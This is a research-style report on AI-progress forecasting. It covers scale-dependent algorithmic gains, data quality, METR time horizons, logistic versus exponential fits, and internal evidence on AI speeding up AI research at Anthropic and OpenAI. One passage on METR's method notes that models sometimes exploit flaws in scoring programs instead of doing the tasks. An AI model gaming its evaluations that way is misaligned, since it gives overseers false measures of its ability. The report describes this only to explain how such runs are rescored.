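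Gundlach and colleagues then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023. At that scale, switching from LSTMs to Transformers improved efficiency by 352×, the new rule for dividing compute improved it by 3.7×, and everything else improved it by 2.6×. Together these gains multiply to about 3,360×, or 2.1× a year. The first two, which depend on scale, account for 88% of the total when measured in logarithms. The team thinks the 6.5× gap between 3,360× and 22,000× could come from data, other innovations or errors in the exponents.

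The weak point is that the curves extend about five orders of magnitude beyond the largest experimental runs, which used on the order of 10^17 FLOP. When the team varied the gap between the exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. That is 1.8× to 2.6× per year, a narrower range than most estimates from past models give. The exponent for the LSTM may also be too pessimistic, because researchers spent years learning to scale Transformers and have done little comparable work on LSTMs. In all these variations, the two scale-dependent improvements accounted for most of the logarithmic gain.

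The share could be even higher. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two papers on mixture-of-experts models that found gains of 7× and 20×, growing with compute. Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant 2×.

### Why scale dependence changes the meaning of the estimates

If an innovation's advantage grows with compute, measured efficiency can rise for years without further innovation. Suppose developers had adopted the Transformer in 2018 and afterwards only made their models larger. An analyst who compared each new model with an LSTM would find that the Transformer's efficiency advantage grew every year.

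Gundlach and colleagues compared a series of increasingly large Transformers, all with the same mixture-of-experts design, against two baselines. The efficiency of the series grew 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but stayed at 2× that of ordinary Transformers, with no growth.

The choice of baseline therefore affects a forecast of effective compute. The scaling curve of a modern Transformer already reflects its steeper slope compared with LSTMs, so a forecaster who predicts ability from that curve and then applies a growth rate measured against LSTMs counts the same benefit twice.

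### Better data as a rival explanation

Gundlach and colleagues varied the design of their models but not the training text, so their experiments cannot show how much of the progress came from data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) varied both. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published model recipe and one public collection of text, then trained models using combinations of the two with up to 10^19 FLOP. Loss on different texts is not comparable, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

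At the largest budget, newer data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and newer model recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The 2019 data came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 data came from a much larger scrape of the web, filtered partly by a classifier trained to recognise useful text.

The gains did not multiply here either. Moving from the 2019 model and data to those of 2025 improved efficiency about 15× in six years, while multiplying the separate gains of 12× and 3.7× would give 44×. The combined gain works out to 1.57× a year, well below the 2.8× of the 2024 study. Patel and Han expect some improvements to help only in larger models.

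Data may matter less at the frontier than in this experiment. Small models have little capacity, so junk text displaces something useful, while a large model can absorb lower-quality text with less harm. Most of the collections Patel and Han tested were selections from the same web archive, and filtering can improve a fixed stock of text only to a limited extent. They also think that counting saved FLOP undervalues work on model design, much of which made very large training runs possible.

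Companies also pay for data that is not in any public collection, such as problems written by experts, and generate synthetic text with their own models. Ho considers both data and scale dependence important. Scale dependence cannot easily explain why models kept improving in the year to early 2026, when Ho judges that training compute grew little. Better data explains this more easily, although estimates of compute for the newest models are weak.

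A rough check on a real model also suggests that better data plays a large role. Nanochat, a small open project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, matches GPT-2's score on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it cost $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. Byrnes guesses that the roughly 600-fold saving is the product of 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from better learning algorithms, 2.5× from software tuning and 8× from better data.

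### If growth in training compute slows

Forecasts of effective compute usually multiply growth in training compute by growth in algorithmic efficiency, treating the two as independent. If efficiency gains come largely from improvements that depend on scale, they would slow if compute growth slowed.

Forethought used figures from an earlier version of the Gundlach experiments to estimate the size of this effect. Algorithmic efficiency doubled about every 7 months as compute rose historically, but it would have doubled about every 13 months if compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP, with most of that gain coming from the Transformer. At half the pace, efficiency growth estimated at 3× a year would fall to 1.7× a year. Effective compute would then grow about 5-fold over three years of constant training compute, rather than the 27-fold predicted by a forecast that treated trends in compute and algorithmic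 efficiency as independent.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe an extreme version of this dependence with a simple formula:

C = min(A, T) × T

Here C is ability, A is the quality of the available algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms help only until A reaches T, after which ability stays at T² until developers add compute. The formula matters for the debate over AI systems that automate AI research, because many new algorithms would achieve little without the compute to exploit them.

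The same paper also offers another interpretation of the historical record. Developers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they were scaling up and so had reason to look for them. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have reason to look for methods that do more with a fixed amount. Past dependence on compute would then overstate how much a slowdown in compute growth would hurt progress. Progress from better data might also continue.

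There is less evidence on post-training. Epoch AI points to experiments by Khatri and co-authors (2025), in which better algorithms for reinforcement learning, the reward-based part of post-training, changed the slope of the training curves. This suggests that the gain from better algorithms depends on scale, but according to Forethought, no published work gives the gain from post-training as a function of compute.

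Forethought argues that two policy consequences follow if scale-dependent improvements remain dominant. A legal cap on the size of training runs would stay effective for longer than the usual estimate of 3× algorithmic progress a year implies, because progress under the cap would be slower. A policy that let compute grow while trying to restrict better algorithms would be harder to sustain, because larger experiments make scale-dependent improvements easier to notice.

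## Benchmark trends and the dispute over curve fitting

Estimates of effective compute vary too widely to show how fast AI models are improving, but benchmarks measure the improvement directly. METR's time horizon and Epoch AI's ECI both show that the leading models have improved quickly and steadily since 2024. Researchers disagree about how long this will last and whether the data could reveal a limit before models reach it.

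### How METR computes a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. METR has since changed the tasks but kept the method.

METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with an average of about five years' experience, and times them on tasks that a program can score automatically. One task, speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies, takes a human about eight hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so if three people succeed in one, two and four hours, the length is two hours. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable human times and relied on an expert's estimate.

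AI models then attempt the same tasks with the same instructions. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, each model makes six independent attempts at every task. Reviewers look for runs in which the model exploited a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the work, and rescore those runs. Each run counts as a pass or a fail.

METR next fits a logistic curve to each model's results, relating the probability of success p to the task's length t:

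p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the time horizon, because p is one half when t equals h. The exponent β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The fitted values of h and β are those that make the observed passes and fails most probable.

For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, METR's results correspond to an h of 12 hours and a β of about 0.6. The curve gives an 80% chance of success on a 70-minute task, 50% on a 12-hour task and 37% on a 30-hour task. Because success falls slowly with task length, small changes in the success rate change the horizon a lot. With the same β, a 55% success rate on 12-hour tasks would have put the model's horizon at about 17 hours.

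Finally, METR estimates the doubling time by fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons against release dates, using only models that set a record on release. Nguyen and Fithian point out that release dates play no part in the earlier steps, so the method does not build in the exponential growth.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR also compares models with someone new to a project, such as a freelancer, and an employee who knows the code would often need less time. Outside software, METR has found similar exponential trends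 but very different horizons.

### Seven months, then about four

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, reaching around 110 minutes with OpenAI's o3. They noted that growth might have sped up in 2024. They calculated that if the seven-month trend continued, within five years AI could do many software tasks that take a person a month.

Early in 2026, METR released a revised set of 228 tasks, up from 170. Of these, 31 took people eight hours or more, up from 14. When METR remeasured 14 models, the doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, partly because METR reused its old estimates for the earliest models, but growth since 2023 looked faster.

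| Period | Task set | Doubling time | Growth per year | Growth over three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | Original | 196 days | 3.6× | 48× |
| Since 2023 | Original | 165 days | 4.6× | 99× |
| Since 2023 | Revised | 131 days | 6.9× | 330× |
| Since 2024 | Original | 109 days | 10× | 1,060× |
| Since 2024 | Revised | 89 days | 17× | 5,250× |

The new tasks lowered the time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 57% and 35% and raised that of GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. The confidence interval for the 131-day doubling time runs from 107 days, which would mean 1,200-fold growth over three years, to 161 days, which would mean 110-fold growth.

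The choice of starting date matters even more. Later starting dates produce faster growth estimates, which could mean progress has sped up, but those estimates also rest on fewer models and shorter periods.

### Where the tasks run out

METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains why the interval is so wide. METR can only estimate a time horizon if some tasks are too hard for the model, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left little evidence of its upper limit. Time horizons have no maximum, unlike percentage scores, which flatten out near one. On MMLU, that maximum is about 93% because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors.

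The estimate is sensitive to individual tasks. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task could have moved an earlier estimate for Opus 4.6 from about 14 and a half hours to 8 or 20 hours. Task lengths are also least reliable for the long tasks. METR had times from successful human attempts for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and no task was longer than about 30 hours.

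METR (2026) tested how much its statistical choices affect its time horizon estimates. The logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail them. Those failures make the whole fitted curve shallower, which pushes the point where predicted success is 50% towards longer tasks. When METR replaced every result on tasks under 15 minutes with a success, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change improved the model's record.

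Most of the other reasonable changes also lowered the figure. Using only tasks that METR had never published lowered it to 7 hours 11 minutes. Correcting for errors in the human times would lower the 12-hour estimate by roughly 25% to 40%, though METR considers that calculation very uncertain. All these results are within the interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve.

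In May 2026, METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. It also leaves models measured above that length out of the fitted trend, and *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of the software business, does the same in its own extrapolation. A trend line fitted this way cannot show whether growth has slowed or sped up beyond 16 hours.

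Longer tasks would help, but timing programmers on them is expensive. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so a single attempt at a 160-hour task would cost $8,000 or more. Many programmers would also have to leave their jobs to take part.

In November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a new assessment that includes tasks METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original set. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon has been doubling every 3.6 months. That is growth of about 10× a year.

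The same update included work that a program cannot easily check. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The steep trend therefore describes tasks with checkable answers and may be a poor guide to work that depends on judgment.

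### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index draws on many benchmarks, so it depends less on any one set of tasks. Epoch AI fits a straight line to the scores of the 13 reasoning models that had the highest score when they came out, from OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024, which scored 137, to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, which scored 162. The line rises 14 points a year.

That pace is equivalent to METR's time horizon doubling every 4.3 months, using Epoch AI's rule of thumb that 5 points correspond to one doubling. This matches METR's figure of 131 days.

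The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the rule of 5 points per doubling came from comparing the two measures. It does suggest that their relationship has stayed roughly the same since then. Epoch AI also found that growth in both measures sped up in 2024, by 90% for the index in April and by 40% for METR's horizon in October. The first reasoning models came out that September, so they can't account for the whole change in the index.

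Scores still vary around the line. For a record-setting model released on 12 November 2026, the line predicts a score of 168, with a 90% prediction interval of 164.5 to 174. By the 5-point rule, that interval spans almost two doublings of task length, so even with a very regular trend, the task length that the next leading model can handle is uncertain by a factor of nearly four.

### The case for an S-curve

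Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania argued in February 2026 that METR's data do not establish exponential growth. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, they took METR's estimates for 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and fitted a logistic curve to the horizon over time:

h(d) = γ / (1 + e^−(δ₁d + δ₂))

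Here d is the release date, γ is the ceiling, and δ₁ and δ₂ set the curve's steepness and position. The curve looks exponential at first, bends at its inflection point and levels off at γ. METR had reported that a fit of this kind put the inflection point far in the future. Ge and his co-authors estimated that it fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper.

A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. On the original tasks, METR estimated 94 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 109 minutes for Grok 4, released in July. A curve that passes between these estimates with its inflection point in June has a ceiling of a little over three hours.

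The two sides reached different answers partly because they measured error differently. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so an error of a factor of two counts the same for an old model as for a new one. The logistic fit minimises squared error in the horizon itself, so a 10% error for GPT-5, at 138 minutes, adds more than six times as much to the total as a factor-of-two error for GPT-4, at about 5 minutes. The 2025 models therefore determine almost the whole curve, and their horizons happened to rise by fairly even amounts, as they would near the middle of an S-curve.

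The paper also offers a reason to expect a plateau. It treats a model's horizon as the product of two abilities:

h = γ₁ × B × (1 + γ₂ × R)

B is base ability, which comes from pre-training and ordinary post-training. R is reasoning ability, which is zero for models without reasoning training. Each follows its own logistic curve, and γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. In the fitted version, base ability passed its inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning ability would pass its own in June 2026.

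When one technology levels off while another is still in its steep phase, the product of their growth curves keeps rising. The paper proves that multiplying several logistic curves with evenly spaced inflections gives exponential growth up to the first inflection, slower and slower exponential growth up to the last, and then a plateau. A long exponential trend could therefore come from a series of separate breakthroughs, in which case it would end if they stopped.

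On this view, future progress depends on whether another advance as large as reasoning arrives in time. Nobody can tell that from a curve fitted to past horizons, and Ge and colleagues leave the question to people who know the technology. They aimed to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile, and they also consider continued exponential growth plausible.

The evidence for the two-part version is thin. That version has six parameters for the shape of growth, against two for METR's trend, and was fitted to only 15 models. Its mean squared error was 204, compared with 340 for METR's curve and 27 for the single logistic curve, though according to the paper these numbers are not strictly comparable. All three measure how well a curve matches the data it was fitted to.

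### Why early data cannot locate a ceiling

METR objects to logistic fits because the early part of a logistic curve looks exponential. METR argues that if the data cover only that part, small differences in the measurements can produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

An example shows how little the early data reveal. Suppose two kinds of AI both start with a horizon of 1 hour and grow at the same initial rate, but one will level off at 50 hours and the other at 5,000. After enough time for n doublings at the initial rate, the horizon is

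h = K / (1 + (K − 1) / 2^n)

where K is the ceiling in hours.

| Doublings at the initial rate | No ceiling | Ceiling of 5,000 hours | Ceiling of 50 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 12 |
| 5 | 32 | 32 | 20 |
| 6 | 64 | 63 | 28 |
| 8 | 256 | 244 | 42 |

After two doublings the curves differ by about 6%, although one ceiling is a hundred times higher than the other. After five doublings they reach 20 and 32 hours. METR's confidence intervals often extend a factor of two in each direction, so a single measurement would not reliably distinguish between the curves until the sixth doubling. If the horizon doubles every 4.3 months, six doublings take just over two years.

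By the formula, a logistic curve falls a factor of two behind an exponential one at about the moment when the exponential would have reached the ceiling, and the logistic curve is by then already at its inflection point. Several measurements together can reveal a bend sooner, especially because METR tests every model on the same tasks, which cancels out some of the errors. But earlier measurements contain less information about the ceiling.

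The difference appears too late to help a policymaker. Over a three-year lead time at this pace, the horizon would grow from 1 hour to about 44 hours with the lower ceiling and about 310 hours with the higher one. But an agency that had to choose its response after the first two doublings would have seen almost identical data in both cases. It would have to look elsewhere for evidence of a ceiling, such as limits on chips, power or money.

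### How the forecasts compare with later models

Models released since the logistic fit can be used to check the forecasts. The table below starts from METR's revised estimate of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and projects growth from there with doubling times of 196 and 131 days. All horizons are in hours.

| Model | Release | METR's estimate | Doubling every 196 days | Doubling every 131 days |
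|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | about 6 | 2.8 | 4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 | 3.4 | 6.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | by November 2026 | about 40 | 9.4 | 29 |

METR published its first estimate for Opus 4.5, 4.8 hours on the original tasks, before the logistic paper appeared, but the paper's data ended with a model released five days before Opus 4.5. The estimate was above the paper's ceiling of a little over three hours, though its interval included the ceiling. The revised tasks tend to give recent models longer horizons. Raising the ceiling by 55% to account for this, the increase METR found for GPT-5, makes it about five hours. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is well above that, although the bottom of its interval is also five hours. A horizon of about a working week is far above the raised ceiling.

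The two-part version did better for a while, because it was built to keep rising until reasoning levelled off. Its forecast stayed close to METR's seven-month trend until July 2026, when that trend reaches five to six hours. After its inflection, reasoning could add at most about one more doubling, so the forecast tops out at roughly 11 hours, less than a third of GPT-6 Astra's horizon.

The seven-month exponential was also too low. It gives 3.4 hours for Opus 4.6, which is below METR's interval. The 131-day trend came closer but still underestimated every model in the table. METR fitted it partly to Opus 4.5, so only the three later models are a real test. METR also changed its tasks over the period these comparisons cover, and the newest estimate comes from the November set.

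The later models' results rule out a plateau at a few hours on METR's tasks, but not one at a few hundred or a few thousand hours, which would produce nearly the same measurements so far. They also don't show that the pace has settled at a particular doubling time, since the doubling time estimated from the 2019 to 2025 data soon proved too long.

### Does each doubling mean the same thing?

All these fits assume that the horizon measures ability well. That assumption is weakest for tasks of about 2 to 30 minutes, where Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty barely rises with length. They estimated each task's difficulty by looking at which AI models solved it. Their method, item-response theory, comes from educational testing, where a question counts as hard if only a few students, mostly the strongest, answer it correctly.

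Nguyen and Fithian found that curves allowing for this flat stretch predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than curves that assumed difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. This held for all 12 of the measures they used.

The correction mostly affects models from the GPT-4 period, whose horizons METR put at 2 to 15 minutes. Some of the new estimates fall outside METR's original confidence intervals. For the strongest models, the old and new curves are nearly the same.

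Nguyen and Fithian, who do not dispute the exponential trend, also rescaled each model's estimated ability to match METR's chart as closely as possible. The result was almost identical to METR's published horizons. The chart may therefore track general ability at software tasks better than it tracks the length of task a model can do, at least for models in the flat stretch.

The same problem could return with longer tasks. METR's measurements had covered tasks of up to about 30 hours, and difficulty may not keep rising at the same rate beyond that. If a 100-hour task is hardly more difficult for an AI than a 30-hour one, a small improvement in ability would produce a sudden jump in the horizon. If difficulty rises more steeply, the horizon would seem to level off even though ability kept growing at the same pace. An analyst fitting a curve to the horizons alone could not tell whether a bend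 in METR's chart came from the tasks or from a change in how fast ability was growing.

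## Data from inside AI companies on the speed of AI research

Every trend line so far assumes that growth will continue at its past rate. If AI systems now help build their successors, the growth rate may be rising, and a forecast based on the old rate would be further off each year. Public benchmark scores show such a change late because companies use their strongest models internally before outsiders can test them, so the earliest evidence comes from the companies' own records.

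### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic opened some of its records to METR from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. According to the newsletter thezvi, which quotes the assessment at length, METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and headcount, spending on AI agents, counts of code, and internal surveys. It also held about 15 interviews with key employees.

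METR measured progress with the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judges overall that Anthropic now improves its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

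Because index points track the logarithm of task length, doubling the pace squares the growth factor. At 1.9 times the industry's pace of 14 points a year, task length would grow about 40-fold a year instead of sevenfold. The ends of METR's interval correspond to 18-fold and 230-fold annual growth. Over a three-year lead time, the faster pace would produce 64,000-fold growth instead of 340-fold. These figures are illustrations rather than forecasts, because nobody knows whether points convert into task length at the same rate for unreleased models, or whether a pace measured over one year will last for three.

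The 1.9× depends partly on models that nobody outside Anthropic has used. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three of them, which finished training between July and October 2026. Anthropic's safety document for its Haiku 5.5 model gave an earlier estimate of 1.7×, and METR's estimate is higher because it includes the newer models. Thezvi concedes that, based on released models alone, one could argue that Anthropic's scores jumped once, with its Mythos model, and otherwise rose at the old rate.

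Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* offers two explanations for that jump that do not involve AI doing research. Mythos may have used more training compute than Anthropic's trend implied, in which case the pace would slow once compute returned to trend. Anthropic may also have tuned its models to its own benchmarks, which would inflate its internal scores relative to Epoch AI's. The later models weaken the idea of a single jump, but outsiders cannot test them, so the concern about tuning remains.

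METR says the estimate could be too high because the index favours tasks with checkable answers, Anthropic's early growth may have been unusually slow, and METR may have given too little weight to causes other than AI. The estimate could also be too low, because some growth rates had risen further in recent months and the index has sometimes understated gains in real-world use.

Outsiders cannot weigh these possibilities themselves. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It also refused a few of METR's requests for data. In KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details are commercially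 sensitive and would help other companies go faster. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies let it use their models for free. It published its conclusions without Anthropic's approval, and it acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than people should have to.

### Anthropic and the rest of the industry

To catch up, a company must improve faster than the leaders for a while. If the leading models gain 14 points a year and a company closes a 7-point gap in the same year, it gains 21 points, 1.5 times the leaders' pace, even though the frontier has not sped up. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam attributes much of Anthropic's public acceleration to this kind of catching up.

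As a rough check, the record score across all developers in Epoch AI's data rose 13 points in the eleven months from o1-mini to GPT-5 in August 2025, and 12 points in the ten months from GPT-5 to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Both are about 14 points a year, so released models from the whole industry show no sign, up to June 2026, of the near-doubling that METR found at Anthropic.

However, catching up cannot explain the gains Anthropic made after it took the lead. Its three unreleased models, which finished training after Claude Fable 5 set the record, raised METR's estimate, and they are too recent to affect the check on released models. For a policymaker, the industry's pace up to mid-2026 is the better-supported figure, but Anthropic's pace suggests that this figure may already be out of date.

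### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR attributes most of the present acceleration to AI, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) puts METR's estimate at about 80%, with much uncertainty. METR thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025. If AI accounts for 80% of the rise in pace from 1 to 1.9 times the old rate, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old rate. AI would then have sped up progress by a factor of about 1.6.

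Anthropic's own position changed quickly over the same months. In its August 2026 risk report, according to Benzinga (2026), the company said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. It had become less confident in that judgement because its tests were becoming too easy for its models. METR read both the public report and a private version, and concluded that the public one understated the acceleration. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee, says that by early November Anthropic was warning investors that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatic acceleration caused by AI.

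Economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to account for much of the acceleration, according to Naam, though their analysis does not establish how much AI contributed. Sceptics at OpenAI and Google DeepMind similarly object that Anthropic's spending on compute has grown even faster than its models' abilities, Hyperdimensional reports.

METR's answer covers only training compute, whose growth it is confident did not speed up. Steady growth in training compute produces steady growth in index scores, so compute could make the scores accelerate only by growing faster. But Anthropic also spends on chips for experiments and for running its own models, and its total compute spending jumped well above trend in the third quarter of 2026. Training compute could have stayed on trend while the other uses grew much faster.

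The two explanations also overlap. When Anthropic pays to run thousands of copies of Claude as research assistants, an economist can correctly count this as higher spending, and METR can correctly count it as help from AI. Separating the two requires knowing how much progress the same money would have bought without the assistants. METR saw unpublished figures on headcount and agent spending that might help answer this. The answer affects forecasts, because an acceleration caused by rising budgets ends when budget growth stops speeding up.

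### Faster coding and faster research

Measures of individual productivity give much larger numbers than 1.9. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, shows engineers merging eight times as much code per day as in earlier years. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the true gain, since it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. In informal Slack polls, employees who used the company's most capable internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and a faster employee does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

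Simple arithmetic explains part of the gap. If a researcher used to spend half the working day on code and now writes it eight times as fast, the whole job goes only about 1.8 times as fast, provided the other half takes as long as before. Even instant coding would only double the overall speed.

Kwa (2026), a note by METR's Thomas Kwa, argues for a larger gain from the same code counts. It says that if each new line is as good and as concise as the old ones, all the standard economic models imply that coding agents more than double a researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagree, and the assumption about quality is doubtful when an agent writes the code. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that a fourfold gain would make AI as useful to Anthropic as having every technical employee work four times as fast at everything, including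 meetings and thinking. It considers a gain that large very unlikely for Mythos.

Self-reports have been unreliable before. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and criticised the company's staff survey for its sample size and for the coarseness and framing of its questions. METR's controlled study in early 2025 found that experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

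That result is now old, and METR (2026) has tried to update it. The follow-up found some evidence of a speed-up, and METR thinks developers probably gain more from AI than they did a year earlier. But METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who was willing to take part, and it could not reliably time people who ran several agents at once. It calls the data very weak evidence for the size of the gain.

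### What OpenAI's agents finish

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, reports how often agents succeed at the tasks the company's researchers give them. An AI classifier went through the researchers' sessions, estimated how long each task would take a person, and checked whether the agent had succeeded where the outcome was clear. Success rates generally rose from January to July across several ranges of task length. However, a person had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours.

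Use of the agents grew faster than their independence. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were running 3.1 workdays of agent work for every workday of human work. Before June, the agents' total had been smaller than the humans'. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. Agents wrote code, monitored training runs and solved enough technical problems that one support team stopped holding office hours. High-level planning remained a very small share of the agents' output.

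In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* extended the series with a revised method. OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46% of two- to four-hour tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher's daily use had reached $2,400.

The rise from 23% to 46% can be converted into growth in METR's time horizon. In METR's formula, the odds of success at a fixed task length are proportional to the time horizon raised to the power β. The odds rose from 0.30 to 0.85 in seven months, a factor of about 2.9. If β is 0.6, as it was for Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon grew 5.7-fold and doubled every 2.8 months. If success falls more steeply with task length in real work, and β is 1, the horizon doubled every 4.6 months. METR's benchmark doubling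 times of 3.6 to 4.3 months lie between these estimates.

The estimated horizons differ in level. With a β of 0.6, a success rate of 46% on tasks of about three hours gives a 50% horizon of roughly two hours. METR estimates a horizon of about 40 hours for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on METR's own tasks.

### Naam's comparison with real tasks

Naam points out this gap and thinks it is even larger at a higher success rate. Agents inside Google succeed 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person about 9 minutes. For OpenAI the figure is 16 minutes, after Naam raised it to allow for unclear or impossible requests and faults in the agents' tools. Naam used Epoch AI's 5-point rule to estimate the task length at which benchmarks would predict 80% success. These estimates were 41 times too long for Google and 33 times too long for OpenAI.

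If real-work horizons grew as fast as benchmark horizons, these ratios would amount to a fixed delay. The last column uses a doubling time of 4.3 months.

| Company | Real tasks, 80% success | Benchmark prediction | Ratio | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 9 minutes | about 6 hours | 41× | 23 months |
| OpenAI | 16 minutes | about 9 hours | 33× | 22 months |

On that reading, a planner who relies on the benchmark chart has the shape of the curve right but the dates almost two years too early. Naam argues that the delay is also lengthening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very fast progress whose team has since updated its forecasts, overestimates real task lengths by a factor of more than 100.

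Differences between the two kinds of data explain part of the gap. METR times newcomers, who may need up to ten times as long as an expert who knows the code. A task that METR counts as two hours could therefore count as 12 minutes in a company's data. Adjusting for a factor of ten would still leave a gap of a factor of three or four. Another difference is that OpenAI's classifier estimates task lengths without timing anyone.

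The 80% success threshold also makes the result fragile. If one request in ten is impossible whatever the agent's ability, the agent must succeed on 89% of the rest to reach 80% overall. With a β of 0.6, that makes the measured horizon about three times shorter. Naam's correction for OpenAI addresses this, but its size depends on a guess about how many requests were impossible. Horizons of 9 and 16 minutes also fall in the range where Nguyen and Fithian found that task length is a poor predictor of difficulty, at least on METR's tasks, so a small change in ability could shift these horizons a lot.

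Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate, and OpenAI finds that they have handed over longer and higher-level tasks as the agents have improved. If the tasks within each length band are getting harder, success rates will rise more slowly than the agents' ability. This could explain some of the slow growth since June, but success rates rose faster in the two-to-four-hour band, which fits this explanation only if the change affected short tasks more. Nobody outside OpenAI has the data to test that.

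These replies only partly close the gap. Benchmarks favour tasks that a program can score, and Naam's central point is that real requests are messier. METR itself found that models do poorly on work without checkable answers, which supports this. A rule about what AI can do unsupervised in a workplace should start from the company data, but the benchmark trend is still the better early sign of how that data will change.

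### When a feedback loop sustains itself

AI can speed up research for a time without starting a runaway process. Cunningham and colleagues work out what would separate the two cases, using the economist's idea of an elasticity, which is the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. They look at how new improvements in algorithmic efficiency respond to the efficiency that researchers have already reached:

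total return = a + b × c

Here a is the direct effect of past progress on new progress. Known ideas help people find new ones, but the easy ideas are found first, so in industries from farming to semiconductors a is well below 1. The product b × c is the loop through AI, in which better algorithms make models more capable (c) and more capable models produce more improvements (b).

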